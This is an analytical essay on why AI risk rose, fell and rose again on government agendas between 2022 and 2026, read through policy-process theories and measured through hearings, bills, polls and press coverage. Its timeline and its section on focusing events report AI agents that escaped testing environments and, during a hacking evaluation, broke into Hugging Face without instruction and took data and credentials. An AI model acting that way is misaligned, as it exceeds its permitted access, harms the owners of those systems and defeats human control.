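# Why AI risk rose, fell and rose again on government agendas: explanations from theories of the policy process

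## What happened between 2022 and 2026, and what an agenda is

AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Governments gave it little attention before 2023 and a great deal in that year, when the United States issued an executive order on AI and Britain convened an international summit. Attention then fell through 2024 and 2025 and rose again from September 2026. The warnings changed much less than the attention did. More senior researchers had already said most of what spread worldwide in September 2026, several times.

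Political scientists have long studied rises and falls of this kind. Policy process theories explain how issues reach governments, get attention and do or do not become policy. The best-known ones grew out of cases such as health care, transport, nuclear power and pollution. Few published studies apply them to AI risk, and fewer still to extinction risk, the risk that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. Applying them to the years since 2022 therefore requires some care about what rose and fell, and according to whom.

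### Three agendas

In political science, an agenda is the set of issues that a group of people takes seriously at a given time, and which group it is matters a good deal.

The public agenda consists of the issues the public and the media are discussing. In the United States, data centres were on it by the spring of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites three polling and tracking organisations that all date the shift in opinion, from an even three-way split to majority opposition, to February and March of that year. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. The political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder used an older term, the "systemic agenda", for something close to the public agenda. The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* gives their definition, which covers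 issues that people think both deserve attention and fall within the government's authority. The second condition matters because people can talk about a danger for years without thinking that a legislature should do anything about it.

The governmental agenda consists of the issues officials are paying serious attention to, and the decision agenda is the shorter list of issues up for a decision, such as a vote. Both terms come from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* appeared in 1984. Kingdon studied the difference mostly by asking people which issues were occupying them. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, he drew on 23 case studies and on 247 interviews, conducted between 1976 and 1979, with people in and around the federal government who worked on health or transport.

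Control of superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task) was on the US Senate's governmental agenda in mid-September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three proposals: Kennedy's kill switch, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators were drafting text and giving interviews, but no proposal had a date for a vote, so the issue had not reached the decision agenda. Federal spending reaches the decision agenda every September, regardless of how much interest it attracts, because the US fiscal year starts on 1 October and parts of the government close if Congress has not approved funding.

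Issues do not have to climb these levels in order. Officials settle many technical matters that the public never hears of, and the public can be alarmed for a long time while officials do nothing. Scholars have tended to study the two sides separately. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) reviewed research on media agendas and on policy agendas and found that the two programmes could benefit from much more contact. In the case of AI, a post with 100 million views is evidence about the public agenda, but showing that it influenced any official requires separate evidence.

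### Why attention is scarce

Explanations of how agendas form usually start with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Decision-makers have limited time, information and ability to think about several things at once, so they cannot weigh every problem on its merits. They pick a few and decide whom to trust on those.

Governments get round part of this limit by dividing the work among many groups that operate at the same time. A farm committee, the agriculture department and the farm lobby can deal with farming while another set of people deals with aviation. Political scientists call each such group of specialised officials, organisations and experts a policy subsystem. But some work can only be done at the top of government. A president can personally push for only a few proposals a year, and a legislative chamber votes on one thing at a time. Issues compete for this top-level attention,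 and when one gets it, others usually have to wait.

The calendar tightens the limit further, because Congress can run short of time to legislate even when demand for action is high. On 16 September 2026, when American politicians were talking about AI risk more than they had in years, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

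Scarcity also means that the size of a problem does not determine its place on an agenda. Kingdon distinguished conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which people think somebody should do something about, and many very bad conditions never come to be seen as problems. Extinction risk is at a particular disadvantage because road-safety campaigners can count deaths each year, but nobody can count deaths from an event that has not happened and could happen only once. An official who takes extinction risk seriously is therefore relying on a forecast and on a judgement about which forecasters to believe.

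### AI, AI risk and extinction risk

"Attention to AI" can mean attention to almost anything: investment, jobs, copyright, chips, electricity bills. Attention to AI risk is narrower, and attention to extinction risk is narrower again. Since extinction risk is a part of AI risk, and AI risk a part of the subject of AI, it is tempting to read a rise in one as a rise in all of them. That would be a mistake for these years. (The division is a working tool for reading the AI record. The classic studies of agendas do not supply it.)

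The Paris summit of February 2025 is the clearest case of attention to AI diverging from attention to AI risk. Attention to AI had rarely been higher in Europe, but AI risk received almost none at the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended and disliked what he saw, described the event in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the President of the European Commission followed with a €200 billion fund. The organisers gave the newly published International AI Safety Report a back room, and groups that wanted to present work on security threats booked hotels around the city. The opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

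The American dispute over data centres is also about AI, but it is mostly about their effects on neighbours and electricity bills rather than AI risk. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said it was not a good thing to build data centres at a rapid rate, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg suggests that these complaints nonetheless prepared the audience for the extinction warnings of September 2026. That may well be right, but nobody can test whether one kind of attention caused the other without measuring them separately.

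Attention to AI risk can also grow without any official mention of extinction. In October 2026 a new White House task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: the security of computer networks and essential services; biological threats and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The last subject could cover a loss of control that ends in extinction or, equally, a model that fills in forms without permission.

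The words people use are an unreliable guide to which AI risks worry them. A Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans favour safety guardrails for AI, but those respondents might have in mind fraud, children's chatbots or human extinction. "Superintelligence" has become ambiguous too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the leaders of the task force now address their warnings to "SI companies". The word's appearance in an American government document after that date is therefore no evidence that the document's author is worried about superintelligence in the sense researchers use.

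### The record, by date

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, releases the chatbot ChatGPT to the public.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, leaves Google in order to speak freely about the risks.
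- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement, with the heads of leading AI companies among its signatories, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that, among many other things, requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.
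- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: A second summit, in Seoul, receives an interim version of the International AI Safety Report.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the next summit in Paris under the name AI Action Summit, and Britain and the United States decline to sign its closing statement.
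- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from the safeguards team at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, with a warning that "the world is in peril".
- June 2026: The US government restricts Anthropic's new model Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June, as Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* records.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic announce, about a week apart, that their models have broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.
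- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies sign a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in posts that reach more than 100 million people overnight.
- 15 September 2026: Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, are pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports.
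- 29 September 2026: The White House unveils an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praises cooperation with the industry over regulation of it, in the account of Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that adopts its charter on 15 October and starts a 120-day clock.
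- 3 November 2026: The Democrats win control of both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January 2027.
- 4 December 2026: Three bills to regulate the most advanced AI are on the table in Congress, none has passed, and the task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Five theories and their questions

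According to the theory of focusing events, which Thomas Birkland developed from a remark of Kingdon's, an issue can jump onto the agenda after a sudden, rare event that is harmful or suggests greater harm to come, and that the public and officials learn of at nearly the same time. Oil spills and earthquakes are the standard examples. The year 2023 is a puzzle for this theory because attention to AI risk rose steeply though no disaster had occurred. Did the release of a popular product have the same effect?

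In Kingdon's multiple streams theory, an issue reaches the decision agenda when a policy entrepreneur joins a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable political conditions during a short policy window. These three streams mostly develop separately. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that spends time, money or reputation to promote a problem or a solution. Mucciaroni traces the theory to the "garbage can" model of how universities make decisions, and notes that Kingdon saw agenda-setting as a mixture of order and chaos. Applying the theory here means identifying which streams were in place in each phase and who, if anyone, joined them.

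In work from around 1990, Peter Haas argued that officials who know they do not understand a technical problem turn to epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy goal. These experts then shape how the government understands the problem. AI researchers raised the alarm in 2023, but other researchers of similar standing thought it was misplaced. It is an open question whether those who raised it were a community in Haas's sense or had only signed the same statements.

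Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium in 1993. In their theory, policy stays much the same for long periods while a small group controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions handle it, then changes abruptly when that control breaks. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the theory as explaining why so many policy areas stay stable when so many things might disturb them, which multiple streams had trouble explaining. For AI risk, the theory suggests examining what each burst of attention left behind, including whether 2023 created institutions that kept working on the problem after most politicians had moved on.

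The oldest of the five is the issue-attention cycle, which Anthony Downs set out in 1972 with the environment as his main example. Public interest rises sharply when people discover a problem and become alarmed, then falls as they realise what they would have to give up to solve it, get bored, or find a newer worry. At first sight, 2024 and 2025 look like a clear example of that fall. Downs accepted that an issue that has been through the cycle may regain public interest from time to time, but it is much less clear whether this covers a return on the scale of September 2026.

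## How attention to AI risk has been measured

All five theories try to explain why attention rises and falls, so testing them requires measuring how much attention an issue received and when. Political scientists usually count hearings, bills, speeches, strategy documents, newspaper articles and answers to polls. There have been a great many of these about AI since 2022, but most researchers count everything about AI together, without separating out AI risk or extinction risk.

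### Hearings, bills and laws

Hearings are a useful indicator of the governmental agenda because committees have little time and every hearing has a date. They also respond to events. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of congressional hearings, shows that the House Committee on Financial Services held clearly more of them after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The newest figures for AI are in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It counted 18 witnesses at AI hearings in Congress in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

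A sevenfold rise in one year is hard to dismiss as an artefact of method, but it is less clear what the witnesses talked about. Stanford HAI sorts them into 12 subjects, the largest being general AI governance (113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025) and national security and defence (74). None of the 12 is catastrophic risk or loss of control. A witness who told senators that AI could kill everyone and a witness who asked for lighter rules on start-ups would probably both be counted under general AI governance. The count also weights every witness equally, although the mix of witnesses has changed. Companies supplied 13% of witnesses in the Congress of 2017–2018 and 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the academic share fell from 26% to 15%.

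Researchers can also read hearings instead of counting them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) does this for six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. A count would weight both the same as the hearing in which industry insiders testified. Reading avoids that mistake, but it is slow, and six hearings from one subcommittee cannot show a trend across Congress.

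Bills are plentiful and easy to count. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that 171 AI bills were proposed in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024, and that four passed in 2024. Introducing a bill takes a member of Congress very little effort, so these figures are better evidence that members are interested in AI than that they treat it as a priority.

Counts of AI bills depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. Heonuk Ha, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found only 204 for the four years from 2021 to 2024, about half as many as Stanford found for 2023 and 2024 alone. Ha explained the study in *Making AI policy* (2025), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Ha took the criteria mainly from the Brennan Center for Justice, and they cover bills that, for example, limit the use of AI, require evaluations or direct agencies to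 study it. Of the 204 bills, 113 came from the House and 91 from the Senate, and Democrats sponsored roughly 70%.

Ha then ran a topic model, an algorithm that sorts texts into piles according to the words that tend to occur together. The researcher chooses the number of piles and names them. Ha chose five:

- technology and innovation
- government operations and content regulation
- research and education
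- data and digital governance
- healthcare and human services

Catastrophic risk is not among the model's five topics. Some bills may still have dealt with it, because a model with only five topics would group a handful of such bills with a larger topic, and Ha gave it summaries of 50 to 100 words instead of full texts. Ha also scored the summaries against lists of positive and negative words. Bills described AI favourably more often than unfavourably, and Democrats' bills were more positive than Republicans'.

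The podcast's host asked another guest, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, whether legislators were treating AI as an ordinary policy problem or a massive risk. Parinandi answered, "A fairly normal policy problem." Parinandi had studied 181 state bills, but only up to 2022, so for later years the answer is an informed impression rather than a finding.

The totals from Stanford's two latest editions, all for AI in general, are as follows.

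| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 171 | 221 | – |
| AI laws passed by US states | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| US federal regulations on AI | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| Legislative sessions mentioning AI, 75 countries and territories | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |

Reports by congressional committees show the same growth: 136 mentions of AI in the Congress of 2023–2024, 83.8% more than in the one before.

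The last row of the table comes closest to a worldwide count of speeches. Stanford HAI counts each session once, however often the term comes up, so a full day's debate on AI counts the same as a passing remark. Spain led in 2024 with 314 sessions, followed by Ireland with 145. Neither country played a large part in the international debate over AI risk, so the ranking may reflect how often parliaments sit and how they publish their records as much as how worried their members are.

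None of these counts distinguishes measures that add regulation from measures that remove or limit it. Stanford HAI includes Trump's order replacing Biden's 2023 order on AI among the federal regulations of 2025, so the number of regulations held steady even as the White House began removing regulation. The 150 state laws also include Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits what the state may restrict.

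Counts from different editions also cannot safely be combined into one series. The 2025 edition counts 27 national AI laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024, while the 2026 edition, after a change of method, counts 25 from 2016 to 2025. Russia had 20 laws in the earlier edition, but the later one lists it among countries that passed "very few, if any".

### What officials write

Strategy documents show how a government understands a subject, which a count of bills cannot do. The best baseline for the period before ChatGPT is *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), by Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University. Schiff read 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the US federal government lists as its key papers on AI. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and framings they contained.

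The results depend on whether one counts every document that mentions a topic or only those in which it is the most frequent framing. Ethics comes up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as the 59 that mention innovation. But innovation is the most frequent framing in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. The first count suggests that Washington cared about AI ethics, while the second casts doubt on that. Schiff mostly shares the doubt, because ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements and to receive less attention in the proposals that followed.

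AI risk barely appears in the documents. The nearest label to the worry that an AI system might pursue the wrong goals is "value alignment". Together with four other social and ethical problems (fairness, inequality, human rights and vulnerable groups), it made up about 16% of all the problems mentioned. Nearly 96% of the events that officials cited were what Schiff calls traditional, such as technical advances and military developments, rather than scandals, disasters and protests. Expert concern also counts as traditional, but the events included little expert alarm. Schiff looked for the well-publicised warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk and found them "hardly present".

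This is good evidence that the executive branch published almost nothing about extinction risk before 2021. Schiff acknowledges that one person did all the coding, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed, and that the sample leaves out hearings, lobbying and private meetings. Officials could also have been worried but seen no advantage in writing it down.

The evidence for Europe extends past the release of ChatGPT. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) combined automated text analysis with close reading to track the language of risk in EU policy documents and media articles. They organised the comparison around two events, the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and the introduction of the EU's AI Act. Four themes stood out: cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and the consequences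 of risks that occur at scale. The last theme could include catastrophe, but extinction as such was not one of the four.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that their narratives about AI changed very little, even after the release of ChatGPT. Throughout the period, the documents described AI as something Europe could govern through coordinated rules, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an announcement from CAIS, a German research centre unconnected with the Center for AI Safety.

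These two findings are compatible because Goldmann and Plümer studied how the story is structured, including who plays the hero and who benefits, while Kajava and colleagues studied which dangers people talked about. A parliament can start discussing new dangers and still tell the same story about its ability to manage them.

The frequency of the word "risk" is a poor measure of governments' concern about AI risk. Chirita et al. (2026) ran a topic model on the national AI strategies of EU member states and found that emphasis had shifted from economic opportunity towards governance, compliance and risk management. A keyword count of "risk" would show rising concern, but much of that rise may reflect governments preparing to comply with the AI Act, which deals much more with hiring software and credit scoring than with loss of control.

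### The press, the public and who moves first

The press became more worried about AI after ChatGPT's release, though mostly about dangers other than extinction. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two coders read 400 randomly chosen news sentences containing language about danger, half from before the release and half from after, and marked whether AI was the source of the danger or a protection against it. One coder saw AI as the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other saw 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's reading and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This category would include both warnings of extinction and vague unease about machines.

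*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes short-term from long-term AI risk, which most other studies do not. It draws on a search of Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. Of the 318 pieces found, 74 were about AI and the rest only mentioned it. Three coders from different disciplines divided the 74 among themselves and sorted them by their central argument. Thirty-one were about short-term risk, meaning a concrete, present problem. Eleven were about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. The other 32 did not argue about risk.

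Articles of all three kinds multiplied from January 2023, and those on short-term risk grew most. So the best-publicised year of extinction warnings so far was, on Swedish opinion pages, mainly a year of argument about bias, jobs and disinformation. The warnings also came from few people. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and authors from industry, some of them writing with academics, wrote the other three. Computer scientists wrote none, and all four by mathematicians were the work of one person. Politicians wrote none either. (The paper's breakdown by type of author does not quite add up to its own totals, but the text confirms that zero.)

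Eleven articles are very few, and the definition is awkward. A terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon within two years would be both a catastrophic and a near-term risk, so it is unclear which category an article about it would belong in. Anyone who thinks extinction could come soon would also object to calling that risk "long-term". Still, Bruinsma and colleagues show that separating the kinds of risk is feasible and changes the results.

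Polls measure the public agenda more directly, usually with an open question. Gallup (2026) asks Americans what they think is the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers. *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 29% named government and political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation. AI was not among these leading answers, even though opinion was turning against data centres around that time.

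This does not contradict the large majority for AI guardrails in the Quinnipiac poll, because Quinnipiac asked people about AI, while Gallup counts it only if they bring it up themselves. If nearly everyone worries a little about an issue but hardly anyone worries about it most, many people will express concern when asked about it, but few will name it as the most important problem. Gallup's question is probably the better guide for a politician deciding what to spend time on. AI has to compete with economic problems, which between 25% and 38% of Americans named in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series during the first nine months of 2026.

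Answers to open-ended questions are also volatile. The share of respondents naming immigration fell from 19% in December 2025 to 10% in January, then rose to 20% in February. Results can also depend on when the interviews take place. Gallup's September 2026 survey began on the first of the month, a week before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Schiff's second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), examines whether officials' interest in AI follows the public's or the other way round. It uses 4.9 million public posts on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used lists of keywords to sort them by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then turned each source's output into a weekly series.

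Any two things that grow over the same years look related, so Schiff used a type of model (ARIMA) that allows for each series' own trend and momentum. One series still helped to predict the other. In a week when public posting was one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about AI 22.4% more than its baseline, while the reverse effect was only 2.4%. Congress posted 13.1% more when the *Times* wrote more, and the *Times* wrote 8.5% more when Congress posted more.

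Those estimates compare activity within the same week, so it is hard to tell which group's activity changed first. A second model, a vector autoregression, included all three groups and estimated how activity in earlier weeks affected activity in later ones. Public posting accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention, and Congress had no comparable influence on the public.

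How closely Congress followed the public's posts about AI depended on the subject. The estimated effect was 20.2% for posts about innovation and close to zero for posts about competition. For ethics it was 13.1%, but the data were too noisy to rule out no effect (p = 0.149). Extinction warnings would be closest to the ethics group, so the study offers little support for the idea that online alarm about AI moves Congress.

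Schiff's study also differs from the case of 2026. People who use the hashtag #AI are not a cross-section of the public, and in 2017–2019 many of them presumably worked in AI. An outside event could have prompted both groups to post, and Schiff calls the causal evidence limited. But the method would suit the weeks after 8 September 2026 very well if someone collected the posts and coded them for AI risk.

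### When the total rises and the share falls

Attention to catastrophic risk can fall while attention to AI grows. Stanford counted 1,557 legislative sessions that mentioned AI in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21%. Nobody appears to have coded these sessions for catastrophic risk, but if it came up in a hypothetical 10% of them in 2023 and 7% in 2024, the number of sessions in which it came up would have fallen by 15%, from about 156 to 132. Any share below about 8.2% in 2024 would have meant fewer such sessions than in 2023.

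American states tripled their output of AI laws between 2023 and 2025. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the risks discussed in reports by state committees set up to study AI with those in research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the research papers. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals or coming into conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the research papers but none of the state reports.

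The study describes frequencies like these as a rough proxy, and a single comparison can show that a share is low but not that it is falling. Even so, the low share means that a tripling of state AI laws is no evidence that state legislators had become more worried about losing control of AI.

### What the story of a rise, a fall and a return rests on

No published series tracks attention to AI risk from 2022 to 2026. The Swedish study ends a week before the Bletchley summit, and the study of the European Parliament ends in 2024. Stanford's counts run to the end of 2025 but do not separate risk from other AI topics. Gallup's poll covers the whole period but records only what people rank first. The statistical test for punctuated equilibrium needs a long run of consistent counts, which does not exist for AI risk.

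The evidence that attention to AI risk rose, fell and rose again comes from dated records of who signed which statement, what governments called their summits and put on the programme, which orders presidents signed and revoked, and what reporters heard in Congress. Anyone can check these facts, but choosing which to include takes judgement, and someone who already believes that attention rose and fell will tend to remember the events that fit.

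This matters more for some periods than others. The evidence is strongest for the rise in 2023, because the number of witnesses jumped in the same year as the executive order and the summit.

The fall in attention is much more open to doubt. Of the counts in the table, only the number of witnesses dropped appreciably, by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025. Bills, state laws and legislative mentions all increased in 2024. The claim that attention fell must therefore be about AI risk specifically, and the evidence for it comes from episodes such as the revoked order and the Paris summit.

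Other episodes suggest that attention did not fall everywhere. The chronologies in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition and its successor include a California bill on safety testing, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in September 2024, and a California law of September 2025 that makes large developers disclose their safety protocols. In August 2025 the EU's duties for general-purpose models came into force, including risk assessments for models that pose systemic risks. So attention probably did fall at the White House and the international summits, but it is doubtful that it fell among governments in general.

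The return of AI risk to government agendas in September 2026 is too recent to appear in any of the annual counts. The main source for it is press reports, which are biased because journalists are more likely to report a sudden panic than steady concern. The draft bills and the charter of the White House task force are firmer evidence, because officials had to spend time on them and put their names to them.

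## Focusing events: whether ChatGPT did the work that disasters do

A common account of 2023 is that the release of ChatGPT suddenly forced politicians to face dangers of AI that specialists had discussed for years, roughly as a tanker wreck forces them to face the dangers of transporting oil. The theory of focusing events is a good way to test this account because its main author defined the term narrowly enough that an event can fail to qualify.

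### Birkland's definition

Kingdon, who coined the term, used it loosely. A disaster could be a focusing event, but so could "a powerful symbol that catches on" or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad, and that later scholars have mostly kept only the part about sudden, unpredictable events. Birkland's own definition dates from 1997, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote it in full (Birkland is one of the colleagues). It has five parts:

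- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The last part matters because officials and companies that hear of a problem before everyone else can prepare an explanation or deal with it quietly. They have no such head start when they and the public learn from the evening news that a tanker has run aground.

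Birkland also writes of *potential* focusing events, since nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will change an agenda. This makes for a better test, because someone who starts with a famous law and looks back for its cause will always find some event. Birkland started with disasters and looked at what followed, and so included those that didn't change an agenda.

### Why some disasters matter more than others

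In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and groups often work hard afterwards to expand or contain an issue. How much an event affects the agenda depends a great deal on which groups are already active in the field.

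The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes shows this best, because both kill people and flatten buildings. Seismologists and engineers were organised well enough to win a national earthquake programme from Congress in 1977. After a large earthquake, they could bring proposals on research and building standards to hearings. No comparable group lobbied Washington about hurricanes, so after a hurricane Congress talked mostly about relief money.

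There were organised groups on both sides of the debate over oil spills, and Congress had argued about liability for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Environmental groups had pictures of oil-soaked birds and a set of demands. The spill broke a deadlock over existing proposals, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

Nuclear power also had two organised sides, but they disagreed about what accidents showed. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, opponents saw a near-catastrophe, while the industry pointed out that the containment building had held. The accident also produced no images comparable to those of an oiled beach.

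An event moves an agenda mainly when organised groups are ready to use it. Even then, attention may not lead to a law. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which repeatedly capture attention but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

### Slow and long crises

COVID-19 exposed a gap in Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the pandemic did not meet it. DeLeo and colleagues checked the pandemic against each part of the definition. It was rare and harmful, but from the point of view of American officials it was not sudden. It also struck the whole world rather than one place, and health officials knew of it at least a week before the general public did.

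It took over the agenda anyway. DeLeo and colleagues modelled how often emerging diseases came up in the *Congressional Record* in each of 103 quarters since 1995. They report that entries rose by about 70% for every 1.7 million COVID-19 cases. (That figure is the model's coefficient, 0.706, read directly as a percentage. The model works on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.706 means roughly a doubling, so the effect was probably larger than they report.)

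They therefore propose sorting crises by how quickly evidence accumulates and how long the effects last. SARS in 2003 was fast and short, which is the classic pattern, and attention faded before anyone learned much. Avian flu was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare. Most Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s were slow and short, and American policymakers hardly noticed them. COVID-19 was fast and long. Such a crisis can open several policy windows, but the early laws tend to deal with the immediate damage. Congress passed 11 COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, none of them aimed at preventing the next pandemic.

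### Three AI events

Three events since 2022 are plausible candidates for focusing events: the release of ChatGPT, the May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and a break-in in July 2026. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several AI models. Agents running on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although no human had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials. The reported damage was to computer systems and data, not to people.

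The verdicts in the table are not Birkland's. They apply the definition to events outside the original studies, and several are open to argument.

| Part of the definition | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, though its popularity took weeks to build | Partly: it appeared in a day, but its organisers planned it | Mostly: the attack peaked within days, after weeks of earlier activity |
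| Relatively rare | Launches are common, but one this popular is rare | No: a well-known open letter had appeared two months earlier | Yes |
| Harmful, or reveals possible harm | No harm from the launch itself; whether it revealed any depends on the viewer | It asserted a future harm but did not demonstrate one | Yes, both |
| Concentrated on a place or community | No | No: it concerned everyone | Yes: one company and its users |
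| Officials and public learn together | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone has reported |
| Overall fit | Weak | Poor | Good |

The extinction statement fits the idea of a focusing event worst, because it warned of danger on a day when nothing had gone wrong. In Birkland's terms, it looks more like something a group does after an event. It came out exactly six months after ChatGPT, when far more people were prepared to listen.

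Of the three, only the break-in resembles the accidents in Birkland's studies. The main doubt is about timing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activity that led to the breach began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its own part in it on 21 July. Some OpenAI staff had seen worrying signs in late May without understanding them. But the definition compares when officials and the public learn of an event, and there is no sign that officials learned of the break-in first, as health officials did with COVID-19.

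### Whether a launch that harmed nobody can count

The definition could include ChatGPT, because an event may qualify by revealing the possibility of future harm. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, for example, hurt nobody in 1957, yet within a year the United States had founded NASA and passed a large education act. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths but still changed how the government regulated reactors. Avian flu never infected more than about 120 people in a year, but in the disease data, eight more human cases were associated with roughly a third more entries in the *Congressional Record*, presumably because members of Congress feared what the virus might become.

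Another reason, specific to AI, is that the officials whose documents Schiff read were already responding mostly to events such as technical advances, and rarely to disasters. It is therefore not very surprising that they responded to a striking new product.

The main argument against counting ChatGPT as a focusing event is that the theory should remain testable. ChatGPT looks like a focusing event largely because so much attention followed it. If whatever comes before a burst of attention counts as a focusing event, then focusing events explain every burst and no evidence could disprove the theory. This is a good reason to prefer Birkland's narrow definition to Kingdon's loose one, under which ChatGPT easily qualifies as a powerful symbol.

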